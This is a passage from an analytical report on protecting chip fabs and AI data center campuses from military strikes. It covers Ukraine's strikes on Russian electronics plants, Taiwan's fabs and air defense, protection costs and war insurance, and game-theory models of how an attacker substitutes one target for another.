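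On March 10, 2026, Ukraine used Storm Shadow cruise missiles instead, each with a 450 kg warhead designed to explode inside a building. At least five hit the main production building and almost completely destroyed it, according to satellite analysis reported in Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Missile Strike Destroys Main Production Facility at Kremniy El Plant*. A week after the strike, *Ukraine launches massed drone attacks on Russia. Day 1483 of the war* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, said no satellite images had yet confirmed the damage.

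Ukraine's General Staff expected production to stop for about six months. Tsybulska cites the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, which expects repairs to take years because sanctions prevent Russia from ordering Western machines and the manufacturers of the plant's Soviet machines no longer exist. But according to the Ukrainian news site Glavnoe, the General Staff reported another strike on the plant on July 7. Either some production had resumed or Ukraine wanted to prevent it, so the damage from the March strike may have been less lasting than the first assessments suggested.

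In June, Ukrainian cruise missiles also hit the Voronezh Semiconductor Device Plant. The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Strikes Electronics Plant in Voronezh, Killing At Least 5* (2026) reports that at least five people died, but the regional governor said most of the staff reached a shelter in time and were unharmed despite severe damage to the building. A staff shelter costs very little compared with a fab, and experienced process engineers may be as hard to replace as the machines.

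### Barriers, backup power and air defense

Barriers work as well for a fab's transformers as for a data center's. A fab that draws 150 MW might need two large transformers and a spare. Sheltering all three at Ukrenergo's price would cost about $9 million, or less than 0.05 percent of the cost of a $20 billion fab. Walls and distance can also protect the water plant, and can shield the main building from a gas explosion.

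The clean room is harder to protect. Fabs usually have long roof spans so that columns don't get in the way of the machines, and a heavy concrete roof would need more support. Dividing the floor into fire compartments is also difficult, because an overhead rail system carries wafers across the whole floor. An owner can reduce the risk by building separate sections, each with its own air supply, but a section that lacks machines for some steps would still depend on its neighbors.

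Fabs in Taiwan already have anchored machines and reinforced structures to withstand earthquakes. These would also help against a near miss, provided the walls and roof stayed sealed. Tsybulska cites a Radio Liberty report that a serious shock to the building makes further clean-room work impossible, even without a direct hit, but Taiwan's earthquakes suggest this claim is overstated.

Backup power is probably the best value. Fabs commonly have it for their safety systems and their most sensitive equipment, but not for the entire load. Running a 150 MW fab for 15 minutes would take 37.5 megawatt-hours of batteries, which is small for a grid battery installation and would have covered the whole outage at Yokkaichi. In longer outages, generators would burn about 250,000 gallons of diesel a day, or 28 tanker truckloads, compared with 190 for a gigawatt campus. They would keep the fab running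 only if its gas and water suppliers had backup power too.

Air defense has less room for error at a fab than at a data center. Suppose an attacker fires 20 missiles and the defenders fire two interceptors at each, with an 80 percent chance of success per shot. The chance that at least one missile gets through is 56 percent. That missile might destroy only one hall on a data center campus with 52 separate halls, but it could stop all production at a fab for months.

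### Could a fab go underground?

Nobody appears to have published a serious engineering assessment of an underground advanced fab, so its feasibility has to be inferred from what a fab requires.

Burial suits some of a fab's requirements, because deep rock has little vibration and a steady temperature. A 150 MW fab also produces far less heat than a gigawatt data center campus. If the cooling water warmed by 10 degrees, the fab would need about 3.6 cubic meters of it a second, compared with 24 for the campus.

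Clean rooms can work underground. SNOLAB, a physics laboratory two kilometers down in a Canadian nickel mine, keeps about 5,000 square meters of laboratory space clean. But Fab 18's first three sections have more than 30 times as much clean-room space, meet much stricter standards, and process thousands of wafers a day.

Size is therefore a serious obstacle. A fab needs space above the clean room for fans and below it for pumps and pipes. If the total height were 30 meters, 160,000 square meters of clean room would require excavating 4.8 million cubic meters, about 34 times the volume of the Gjøvik ice hockey arena. The rail system would also have to carry wafers through tunnels between the cavern's parallel halls.

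Safety may be an even greater problem for an underground fab. Some of the gases that fabs use are highly toxic, and silane, one of the most common, can ignite on contact with air. A fab has to replace hundreds of cubic meters of air a second to carry fumes away. Its air shafts would be much smaller than those of an air-cooled gigawatt data center, but they would need blast valves, and closing the valves would stop production. In an emergency, staff would also have to escape through tunnels that might fill with gas.

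A buried fab might survive a heavy bomb and still stop working, because rock carries shock well. It would then have misaligned machines and spoiled wafers, much like a fab after an earthquake. That is much better than losing the building, but it is a modest benefit for such a large excavation. Owners would do better to bury smaller things, such as water tanks, electrical equipment and spare parts.

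### Taiwan's fabs and its air defense

Most of the world's advanced fabs are in Taiwan, less than 200 kilometers across the strait from China. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that Taiwan had 92 percent of the most advanced capacity for logic chips, which do calculations, in 2019. In a later report, they estimated its share at 69 percent for 2022, with the rest in South Korea. AI depends more heavily on Taiwan, because Nvidia and most other designers of leading AI chips use TSMC.

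The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had about 900 short-range ballistic missiles. Taiwan has American Patriots and its own Sky Bow missiles to defend against them. In October 2025 President Lai Ching-te announced T-Dome, a plan to connect sensors and several layers of interceptors in one network. The next month he proposed a special defense budget of NT$1.25 trillion, about $40 billion, over eight years for T-Dome and other weapons.

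Funding is the immediate difficulty. *Enemy within?* (Chung, 2026) reports that the special bill could not include Strong Bow, a new Taiwanese interceptor designed to hit ballistic missiles at higher altitudes. Officials also saw shrinking chances of getting supplementary funds for it in 2026. David Feith, a former US National Security Council official, told a forum in Taipei that Taiwan's role in the AI supply chain was irreplaceable for the foreseeable future. He added that underinvestment in asymmetric defense, meaning weapons that let a small force hold off a larger one, would be concerning (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*).

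Lai has presented T-Dome mainly as protection for the population. The government hasn't published a ranking of the sites it would defend, so outsiders can't tell whether fabs would come before or after air bases and power stations. TSMC's main fabs are near large cities, so batteries that protect the population should give them some cover too. But the fabs depend on the island's grid and reservoirs, and an attack on those could halt production without damaging the fabs.

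Taiwan also relies on its fabs to discourage an attack. Under the "silicon shield" theory, China would hesitate to attack because it needs the chips, and the United States would help defend Taiwan for the same reason. *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) describes a broader effort to deter Beijing with advanced chips and drones. The theory is hard to test, and deterrence gives a fab no physical protection once missiles are in the air.

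### Fabs in Arizona and Japan

The chip industry disperses production by building fabs abroad. A Taiwanese company that does this must build complete new factories, though it does not have to move its existing machines.

| TSMC fab | Construction began | Production | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | 2021 | Late 2024 | 4 nm |
| Arizona, second | 2022 | Planned for 2027 | 3 nm |
| Arizona, third | 2025 | Planned for the end of the decade | 2 nm and newer |
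| Kumamoto, Japan, first | 2022 | Late 2024 | 12 to 28 nm |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second | 2025 | Planned for the late 2020s | 3 nm, under a plan announced in 2026 |

TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction to full production, and its first Kumamoto fab took under three. The Kumamoto fab cost about $8.6 billion, but it makes older kinds of chips. TSMC put the cost of its first three Arizona fabs at more than $65 billion. In 2025 it raised its planned American investment to $165 billion, for six fabs and other facilities. It pledged another $100 billion in July 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).

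Arizona is far beyond the range of the missiles that threaten Taiwan. Kumamoto is about 900 kilometers from Shanghai, so Chinese medium-range missiles can reach it, though an attack there would bring Japan into the war.

Even when complete, TSMC's Arizona site would replace only part of Taiwan's production, since TSMC expects it to have about 30 percent of the company's capacity for 2 nm and newer chips. After the July pledge, Taiwan's government said it would work to keep the most advanced technology in Taiwan. Its position follows from the idea of the silicon shield, that other countries may have less reason to defend Taiwan if they can make more chips themselves. For buyers of AI chips, however, more production abroad makes supply more secure.

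New fabs also need suppliers nearby. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan raising $4 billion to build industrial park in Texas* describes a plan to bring over the small manufacturers that TSMC and the electronics maker Foxconn depend on. Feith warned that factory permits could slow Taiwanese projects in the United States. Fabs abroad share some weak points with those in Taiwan. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced lithography machines, and most AI chips still go through packaging plants in Asia.

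### Why stockpiles help

A strike on a data center interrupts its users the same day, but the effects of losing a fab take longer to appear. Chips the fab has already made keep running, and those in the supply chain keep arriving for weeks or months. Tsybulska expects the shortage from the strike on Kremniy El to grow gradually because Russia had stocks of components at the time.

If a country lost its entire supply of new AI chips and 5 percent of its existing chips failed each year, it would still have 81 percent of its original computing power after four years, roughly the time it takes to build a replacement fab. Existing services could mostly continue, perhaps with older models. But if the country had expected to double its computing power every year, it would have only about 5 percent of what it had planned. Losing a fab is therefore much more serious for a state trying to win an AI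 race than for one trying to keep its current systems running.

A reserve of spare chips would partly offset the loss, but it would be expensive. Spares for a tenth of the computing hardware in a one-gigawatt campus would cost about $2 billion and lose about $400 million in value each year if chips are useful for five years. Military chips are easier to stockpile because a missile designed around a 500-nanometer chip can use one that has spent ten years in a warehouse, whereas an AI developer would have replaced its hardware twice in that time.

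## What protection costs and who would pay

Chips and the racks that hold them account for about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, so even expensive walls, guns or tunnels add fairly little to the total. Opening a year late may cost the owner more than the protection itself. Owners bear only part of the harm when a site goes down, so they have less reason to protect it than the country does.

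### The price of a gigawatt

In October 2026 the broker Bernstein estimated that a 1 GW data center would cost $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion, depending on the chips, according to the Chinese news service Cailian Press. The most expensive version uses Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks.

| Part | Cost per gigawatt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Racks, including chips, memory and networking | $26.8 billion | 68% |
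| Land and buildings | $4.5 billion | 11% |
| Power equipment | $3.2 billion | 8% |
| Other electrical and mechanical equipment | $3.2 billion | 8% |
| Cooling | $1.8 billion | 5% |

These estimates change quickly. In June, Bernstein estimated that the same campus would cost $47.3 billion, the financial news site Wallstreetcn reported. Bernstein then lowered its price forecast for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, and its figure for how much storage each rack holds. These changes cut the campus estimate by almost $8 billion in four months, which is more than most kinds of protection would cost.

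Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt is a year old and predates these racks. The examples below still use it because it is a round number and matches the reported cost of Stargate UAE. Protection would be a smaller share of the total cost at the newer prices.

The $30 billion reported for Stargate UAE almost certainly covers only the first gigawatt, though reports disagree. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Iran Threatens to Bomb $30B Stargate AI Datacenter in the UAE* gives it as the value of a project that starts at 200 MW and grows to 1 GW. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, applies it to the full 5 GW campus and notes that the estimate had been in the $20 billion range the previous spring. But five gigawatts would cost at least $170 billion at Bernstein's prices, and more than $60 billion even without the racks.

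### What each measure adds

| Measure | Rough cost for a 1 GW campus | Share of $30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fast fiber to other sites, at the price of the 10 GW network described earlier | $40 million | 0.1% |
| Concrete shelters for 15 large transformers | $45–180 million | 0.15–0.6% |
| Guns and interceptor drones | $200 million | 0.7% |
| One Patriot battery with missiles | $1.1 billion | 4% |
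| Walls and other hardening across the site | $1.5–2.1 billion | 5–7% |
| Burying the server halls | $1.3–5 billion | 4–17% |

*Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, cites an estimate that perimeter walls and protection for servers add 5 to 7 percent to the cost of a data center. The estimate comes from Integrated Security Systems, which makes and sells blast-proof panels. Russian experts gave a similar range of 5 to 10 percent. If the company's percentage applies only to construction and excludes the racks, the added cost would be less than $1 billion.

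The drone defense in the table consists of two gun systems and 2,000 interceptor drones at $3,000 each. Rheinmetall, a German arms company, sold two of its four-gun Skynex systems for €182 million in 2022, or a little under $100 million each. The owner would also have to pay crews to be on duty day and night.

A new Patriot battery costs about $1.1 billion, by public estimates. The radar, launchers and control station account for about $400 million of that, and missiles for the rest. A company could afford one, but it would need a government's permission to buy it and about 90 trained soldiers to run it, and it would have to wait its turn for interceptors.

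The cost of building underground is less certain. Larry Hall, who owns the Kansas bunker company Survival Condo, told Jones that a new underground data center built to withstand a nuclear attack costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, before power, cooling and servers. That is twice the price of a surface building. He expects construction to take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three for a surface building. Hall has reason to make bunkers sound affordable because he sells them, and most of his clients want something smaller than an ordinary data center. The cheapest project his firm has priced was an existing bunker of 54,000 square feet for $45 million, or about $830 per square foot.

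The Renaissance design for up to 1,000 MW of servers covers 30 acres, or about 1.3 million square feet. At Hall's prices, that much floor space would cost $1.3 billion on the surface and $2.6 billion underground, so burial would add $1.3 billion. Other methods give higher figures. Doubling Bernstein's allowance for land and buildings would add $4.5 billion. If Denis Patrikeev's estimate of 30 to 40 percent extra applies to everything except the racks, burial would add $3.8 billion to $5.1 billion.

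No engineering firm seems to have published a price for a cavern that could hold a gigawatt data center. Singapore's Jurong Rock Caverns, which store oil more than 100 meters underground, give a rough idea of the digging cost. The first phase opened in 2014 and cost about $750 million for 1.47 million cubic meters of storage. At the same rate, excavating 1.2 million cubic meters of rock for 30 acres of halls would cost about $600 million. A data center cavern could easily cost several times as much, because construction prices have risen since then and it would need power, cooling and fire exits that oil storage doesn't. Even at $3 billion, the cavern would cost far less than the racks inside it.

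### When protection pays for itself

An owner can compare the cost of protection with the loss it would prevent. Protection pays, on average, if the chance of an attack during the life of the campus is higher than:

Break-even chance = (cost of protection + cost of delay) / (value of the campus × reduction in the share lost)

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack would destroy half of an unprotected $30 billion campus, and that $1.5 billion of protection would reduce the loss to 20 percent. In an attack, the protection would save 30 percent of $30 billion, or $9 billion. It would break even if the chance of an attack were 1.5 / 9, or about 17 percent, over the period it covers. If that period is 15 years, the chance is about 1.2 percent a year.

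Delay can reverse the result. If the protection also makes the campus open a year late and the owner loses $10 billion in earnings, the total cost is $11.5 billion. That is more than the $9 billion the protection would save in an attack, so the owner would lose money even if an attack were certain.

The $10 billion is at the high end of what published estimates support. A newer Epoch AI model estimates that owning a data center with 1 GW of servers costs $8.5 billion a year, including a share of the price of the chips and buildings. For a campus with 1 GW of total power, the cost is about $6.5 billion a year. The campus has to earn at least that much to cover its costs, so $6.5 billion is a reasonable minimum for a year's lost revenue. If the chips last only three years, the yearly cost rises to about $10 billion. Bernstein gets $6.6 billion a year by dividing its $39.5 billion evenly over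 six years.

With a delay cost of $6.5 billion, protection would be worth the money only if the owner put the chance of an attack above 89 percent.

Lost revenue overstates the harm if the owner has not yet bought the chips, because it doesn't have to pay for them during the delay and can buy newer ones later. At Epoch AI's rate of 13 percent a year for buildings, leaving $10 billion of halls, land and power equipment unused for a year costs about $1.3 billion. The owner would also lose the profit the campus would have made, which could be large when computing is scarce.

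A landlord may lose more. Sedat Kunt of the insurance broker Marsh says in ENR's *Billions of Dollars in Data Center Construction Risk Is Uninsured* that the rent lost to a delay can sometimes almost equal the construction cost. He does not say how long such a delay would be.

The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. Each row changes the starting case only as described.

| Assumptions | Total cost | Saved in an attack | Break-even chance |
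|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $1.5 billion | $9 billion | 17% |
| Transformer shelters only, which reduce the loss from 50% to 45% | $45 million | $1.5 billion | 3% |
| The damaged part of the campus also loses a year's revenue | $1.5 billion | $11 billion | 14% |
| The campus is worth $20 billion on average, because chips lose value | $1.5 billion | $6 billion | 25% |
| Heavier weapons, so protection reduces the loss only to 40% | $1.5 billion | $3 billion | 50% |
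| One-year delay before the owner buys chips | $2.8 billion | $9 billion | 31% |
| One-year delay with the chips already bought | $8 billion | $9 billion | 89% |
| One-year delay that costs $10 billion | $11.5 billion | $9 billion | Never pays |
| Burial for $4 billion, which reduces the loss to 10%, with a one-year delay before the owner buys chips | $5.3 billion | $12 billion | 44% |

Whether protection is worth its cost depends more on delay and the type of weapon than on the price of concrete. Shelters, nets and fire walls need not delay a new campus if they are planned from the start, since crews can build them while the owner waits for transformers. Burial is likely to add months or years. On these numbers, an owner should buy cheap protection even against a small risk, but should bury a commercial campus only when the risk is high or the chips are irreplaceable.

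### What insurers charge

The price of war insurance reflects what some well-informed people think the chance of an attack is, which nobody can measure directly. Ordinary property policies exclude war, so owners buy separate cover. In *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026), Joe Peiser of the insurance broker Aon says that $100 million of cover against war and terrorism in the Middle East cost $250,000 a year before the war with Iran and $5 million a year by early April. *Middle East firms rush for war cover* (Business Insurance, 2026) reports that S&P Global Ratings put the price for Gulf real estate higher, at 6 to 8 percent of the property's value, compared with well below 1 percent in peacetime.

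Before the war, Aon's price was 0.25 percent of the insured value per year. If a typical attack destroys half a campus and the premium covers only expected losses, that price implies an attack about once in 200 years. The chance of an attack over 15 years would be 7 percent, well below the 17 percent needed in the starting case. By this measure, companies that built unprotected data centers in the Gulf before 2026 were making a normal commercial decision.

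The April price of 5 percent implies a 10 percent chance of attack each year. At that rate, the cumulative chance of attack would pass the 17 percent threshold in less than two years. The true chance was probably lower, because insurers also charge for profit and uncertainty, and a price set during a war is a poor guide to the risk over the next 15 years. But insuring a $30 billion campus at 5 percent would cost $1.5 billion a year, as much as the entire protection package in the example.

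No insurer would have sold that much cover anyway. Peiser said that before the war, data center developers could buy up to $3 billion of war cover for one property, but by April they could buy only about $100 million. That is about 0.3 percent of the value of a $30 billion campus. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the power company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could destroy. He was right that insurers had largely withdrawn, but a Shahed costs more than $5,000, and one drone would be unlikely to destroy a whole campus.

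Large campuses were difficult to insure even against fire and storms. Patricia Kwan of S&P told ENR that insurers cover "only a third, maybe at best half" of a campus's value. They usually set the limit by estimating the largest loss one fire or tornado is likely to cause. For a $10 billion project, Kunt starts at $2.5 billion. Munich Re, one of the world's largest insurers of other insurers, offers about $250 million per data center project, so $10 billion of cover requires 40 or more companies, according to Insurance Business' *The coverage ceiling arrives for hyperscale data centers*.

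War adds to this problem because one night of attacks can damage many insured properties. A developer and its tenant may insure property on the same campus separately, and an insurer that covered both could face their claims at once. Aon's Caroline St. Clair told ENR that the combined value for everyone with a stake in one campus can easily exceed $50 billion.

### Who bears the loss

Without war insurance, the owner bears nearly all the cost of physical damage to a campus, which is a strong reason to protect it. Lenders give owners another reason. Allianz Commercial's *Questions and answers* (2026) describes comprehensive insurance as a condition for financing large projects. Delpuech (2026), in *Viewpoint*, writes that lenders and investors may shift toward sites that owners can credibly restore after damage. FM Global, which insures many large data centers, is known for strict design requirements,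 and a war insurer could similarly require fire walls and shelters before offering cover.

But the owner does not bear the whole loss. When Amazon's UAE data centers failed, banks, payment firms and Careem's drivers lost business too. A cloud contract usually limits what the provider owes its customers, often to a refund or credit for the service they didn't get. Many contracts also have a force majeure clause, which excuses a company from its obligations after events beyond its control, such as a war. Yandex's October disclaimer of liability for drone attacks has a similar effect. Customers can move to another provider, but they can't easily recover what they lost.

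Suppose an attack would cost the rest of the country as much as it would cost the owner. If spending $1.5 billion on protection would save the owner $9 billion in an attack, it would save the country as a whole $18 billion. The protection would break even for the owner at a 17 percent chance of attack, and for the country at 8 percent. If the actual chance is 10 percent, the average saving is $1.8 billion for the country, which is more than the protection costs, but only $0.9 billion for the owner.

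Unlike a country, a company can also leave when the risk rises. Pure Data Centre Group, whose site in the region was damaged, paused its investment there. A developer that may sell its buildings in a few years has less reason to pay for walls that should last for decades. Competition also discourages spending, because a company rushing to open a campus may not want to wait for protection that its rivals have skipped.

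Insurance could make this problem worse. When war cover cost 0.25 percent a year whether or not a building had any protection, an owner gained little by adding concrete. Hoffman reports that insurers had about $50 billion of war policies in force in the Middle East at premiums too low for the new risk. Until those policies expired, owners who held them had less to lose than owners trying to buy cover in April. McGuireWoods' *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud* (2026) warns that new policies may add exclusions.

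### Owners, customers and the state

Owners could pay for most above-ground protection out of an ordinary construction budget. At Epoch AI's annual rate of 13 percent, $1.5 billion of protection would cost about $195 million a year over the life of the buildings. That is 3 percent of the $6.5 billion a year it costs to own the campus, so owners could cover it by raising prices about 3 percent.

Customers are more likely to pay for protection when they have few alternatives, as in Russia. The Insider reports that some Russian data centers began improving the protection of their outdoor equipment within days of the October strikes, and that their customers would eventually pay for it through higher cloud prices. Market participants also expected prices to rise because the strikes had left too little computing capacity. Yandex had already raised some prices by a total of 16.6 percent in 2025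 and 2026, before the strikes, so protection doesn't account for all of the increase in customers' bills.

A Gulf operator has less freedom to raise prices because its foreign customers can use data centers elsewhere. Mayank Maheshwari of Morgan Stanley said large cloud companies could move projects from the Middle East to Southeast Asia, Japan or Australia, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything data center builders and hyperscalers could wish for*. If customers will not pay more, the owner has to accept a lower profit or ask the government for help.

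A government can help by extending its existing air defenses to cover the campus, paying part of the cost of shelters, or promising to compensate owners for war damage. Britain had a state compensation scheme in the Second World War, and a 1941 law required property owners to contribute to it. Israel has a fund that pays for direct war damage to buildings and their contents. A compensation fund costs little if no attack comes, but it can discourage owners from protecting their buildings unless the government pays full compensation only to those who have met a building standard.

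The government could justify paying for part of the protection because the public benefits from it too. In the example with a 10 percent chance of attack, the owner would spend up to $0.9 billion on protection that costs $1.5 billion. A government contribution of just over $0.6 billion would persuade the owner to build it, and the country would still benefit overall. This calculation depends on an estimate of what the rest of the country would lose in an attack, which the owner has an incentive to exaggerate.

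There are good arguments against the government paying for protection. The companies that own the largest campuses are among the richest in the world, and many would pay for cheap protection themselves if the state didn't. A subsidy can also encourage them to build in dangerous places by making it cheaper to be there. The same money might protect more people if spent on hospitals, water plants or the electricity grid. If a campus mostly serves customers abroad, taxpayers would be paying for benefits that go to other countries. A government may also overpay, as Ukraine's did for some of its transformer shelters.

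A government could instead require owners to build to a protection standard at their own expense, as it does for fire safety. This avoids spending tax money and treats all owners alike. It works best when companies have strong reasons to be in the country, because otherwise they may build somewhere with weaker rules. A rule requiring shelters that add less than 1 percent to the cost of a campus seems unlikely to drive projects away, but one requiring burial might.

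The case for public money is strongest for missile defense, because companies generally can't buy or operate it themselves. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) compares two ways to provide it. Gulf states could put dedicated defenses around data center clusters, or treat data centers like hospitals and power grids and protect them with the national system. Soliman notes that defending a whole country is usually harder than defending a few sites, so relying on national defenses could cost more. But a country that needs national defenses for its cities would pay little extra to protect a data center in an area they already cover.

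Soliman also asks whether a 50 MW site deserves the same protection as a 5 GW cluster. A sensible rule would be based on what the site does as well as its size. A small data center that handles hospital records or bank payments may do more for the public than a large campus that trains a commercial chatbot.

In the Gulf, the owner and the state are often hard to separate. According to Soliman, Gulf governments provide the capital for many of these projects, which greatly reduces the risk to American cloud companies. A sovereign fund that owns a campus bears the loss if it is damaged, and its government is also accountable for the wider harm to the country. This makes underinvestment in protection less likely, but it also means the public already carries much of the risk.

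The war has had a similar effect on other Gulf industries. MEED's *Insurers will only cover a fraction of war damage* reports that policy limits will leave oil and gas companies and governments to pay for much of the rebuilding.

### Why investment in the Gulf continues

Soliman argues that Iran's attacks did not change the reasons for building AI data centers in the Gulf. Governments there can commit capital for decades, energy is cheap, and the region is close to users in South Asia, East Africa and the eastern Mediterranean. He expects the Gulf states to keep building and to treat defense as part of the cost.

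The capital argument is the most convincing. A private lender may refuse to finance an uninsured campus, but a sovereign fund can choose to accept the risk. Energy is a slightly weaker advantage because, as Soliman acknowledges, Iran could also attack power plants. The Gulf's location matters for live speech or automated trading, but much less for chatbots. A request from South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to reach the Gulf and return, compared with 150 to 200 for the American East Coast.

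Construction has continued. Khazna, the company building the Abu Dhabi campus, told Fattah and colleagues that it would deliver the first 200 MW in the fourth quarter of 2026 and had seen no slowdown in demand. Before the war, the Emirati fund Mubadala had said the third quarter, so the project had slipped by about three months. Brookfield Asset Management has said its $20 billion partnership with Qatar's sovereign fund will go ahead. Mark Whyte of the consultancy Control Risks told Tom's Hardware that he saw no slowdown in activity, though his firm sells advice to companies working in risky places.

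New commitments are better evidence of investors' views than projects begun before the war, because an owner may finish a half-built campus that it wouldn't start today. The new commitments from American companies are fairly small. Amazon announced up to 50 MW in a Saudi AI zone by 2028, or one-twentieth of a gigawatt campus. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, plans more than 6 GW and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. Six gigawatts would cost over $200 billion at Bernstein's prices, so the $2.5 billion would cover about 1 percent.

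Jacopo Pichelli, an adviser to data center operators in the region, told Fattah and colleagues that local investors were undeterred, while some international investors were continuing almost as before and others were waiting. Tom's Hardware expects the largest state-backed projects to go ahead, but smaller ones that depend on outside debt to be harder to justify. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reports that investors and analysts expected Europe to gain as businesses stored data in more places, and the UAE to remain active, perhaps building more abroad.

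Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, thinks the region's funds are able to handle both construction and electricity. He is less sure about demand. If Western cloud companies don't commit themselves for many years, he warns, the funds could be left with "high-tech real estate with empty servers". In that case the Gulf states would be paying to protect campuses that earned too little to cover the cost.

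## How protection changes a rival's choice of target

If a company builds walls around its campus, an enemy may attack the campus's power supply instead. Researchers call this target substitution. Because of it, protecting one site can reduce a country's total risk by much less than it reduces the risk to that site. The break-even calculations in the previous section left this out by assuming that the enemy would attack the same campus whether or not it was protected.

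### What metal detectors did to hijacking

The best-known evidence comes from American airports, which installed metal detectors in January 1973. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, show that hijackings fell sharply over the next three years, while kidnappings and other kinds of hostage-taking rose. A kidnapping can bring a group much the same gains as a hijacking, including ransom, prisoner releases and publicity.

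Enders and Sandler (1993) tested the connection with quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They tracked how several kinds of attack rose and fell together, and looked for changes when a new policy began. They found that the detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges. *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, a University of Alabama account of Enders's research, describes the switch from hijackings to kidnappings and hostage-taking as one for one.

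CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention programs, gives average figures from a 2006 review of five studies. Tighter airport security reduced hijackings by about 6.25 per unit of time and increased other attacks by about 6.8. These averages suggest that other attacks replaced nearly all the prevented hijackings, but the effect on total attacks was not statistically significant, so the total could also have risen or fallen modestly. The studies compared the years before and after the change, so something else may explain part of the increase in other attacks.

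The switch probably led to more deaths, because kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings did. Some attackers also got around the detectors by smuggling plastic guns aboard or threatening passengers with bottles of supposedly flammable liquid. Similarly, after the United States strengthened its embassies in the 1970s and 1980s, there were fewer attacks on embassy grounds and more on American diplomats elsewhere.

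Attacks on Ukraine's transformers are a closer parallel than hijackings, because states at war have different aims from hijackers. According to Serhiy Nahornyak, Russia was hitting the lightly protected transformers and leaving those in concrete shelters alone.

### An attacker with three targets

Suppose an attacker is choosing among a data center campus, the campus's power supply and a chip factory. It multiplies the value it places on each target by the chance that an attack would succeed, and strikes the target with the highest result.

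| Target | Value to the attacker | Chance of success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 100 | 0.8 | 80 |
| Power supply | 60 | 0.9 | 54 |
| Fab | 90 | 0.5 | 45 |

The attacker would strike the campus, so the defender protects it well enough to cut the chance of success there from 0.8 to 0.3. This lowers the value of attacking the campus by 50, from 80 to 30. But the attacker can switch to the power supply, where an attack is worth 54, so its best result falls by only 26.

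Once the chance of success at the campus drops below 0.54, the power supply becomes the better target and the attacker switches to it. Cutting the chance further, to 0.3, gained the defender nothing, and the money for that extra protection would have done more good at the power supply.

This leads to a general rule. The defender should protect the most attractive target until it is worth no more to the attacker than the second, then protect both until they match the third, and so on until the money runs out. If a is the value of a target to the attacker and T is the lowest level the defender can afford to reach, the chance of success at each target that needs protection should be:

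p = T / a

A target already worth less than T can be left as it is. Suppose one unit of money spent on any one target lowers the chance that an attack on it succeeds by 0.01.

| Spending | Campus | Power supply | Fab | Attacker's best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 80 |
| 50 units, all on the campus | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 54 |
| 26 units, by the rule | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 54 |
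| 50 units, by the rule | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 45 |
| 107 units, by the rule | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 30 |

If the defender follows the rule, it can spend 26 units and get the same result as it got by spending 50 on the campus alone. Protection also becomes less efficient as the defender spends more. The first 26 units lower the attacker's best result by 26, but the next 24 lower it by only 9, because the defender then has to protect two targets at once.

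In *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (2009), the political scientist Robert Powell models a defender who divides a limited budget among several sites before an attacker chooses one. The defender does best by minimizing the most the attacker can gain, even when the two sides value the sites differently.

The earlier *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) adds measures that protect every site, such as border defense and intelligence. Regional air defense can work similarly. If it stopped a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the three targets would be worth 60, 40.5 and about 34. The campus would still be the best target, so the attacker would have no reason to switch, and the defender would get the full benefit of 20.

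Powell also considers threats that can arise naturally or from a deliberate attack, such as disease. Backup power at a data center is comparable because it is useful in a storm even if the enemy attacks another target.

### When protecting one site makes the total loss worse

The defender may rank the targets differently from the attacker. Suppose the country's loss would be 100 if it lost the campus and 150 if it lost the campus's power supply, which also serves a city. Before the defender spends anything, the attacker strikes the campus, and the country's expected loss is 0.8 × 100, or 80. If the defender pays to cut the attacker's chance of success at the campus from 0.8 to 0.3, the attacker switches to the power supply, and the spending has raised the country's expected loss to 0.9 × 150, or 135.

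If the defender had stopped at 0.55, the campus would have been worth 55 to the attacker, slightly more than the power supply. The attacker would still have chosen the campus, and the expected loss would have been 55.

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) reaches a similar result with a more general model, in which the defender sometimes prefers to leave a site more vulnerable than necessary, even when extra protection is free. In a draft summary of the model with the same title, Bier (2005) writes that a site can be "too secure" if protecting it shifts too much of the risk to other sites.

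No government knows a rival's values well enough to stop at exactly 0.55. The defender in Bier's model doesn't know them either, so it has to hedge. Suppose the power supply in the example is worth either 40 or 80 to the attacker, with equal odds. Cutting the chance that an attack on the campus succeeds from 0.54 to 0.45 is now useful half the time, because an attacker who values the power supply at only 40 would otherwise still choose the campus. The safest practical lesson is to protect a shared power supply before the campus, or at the same time.

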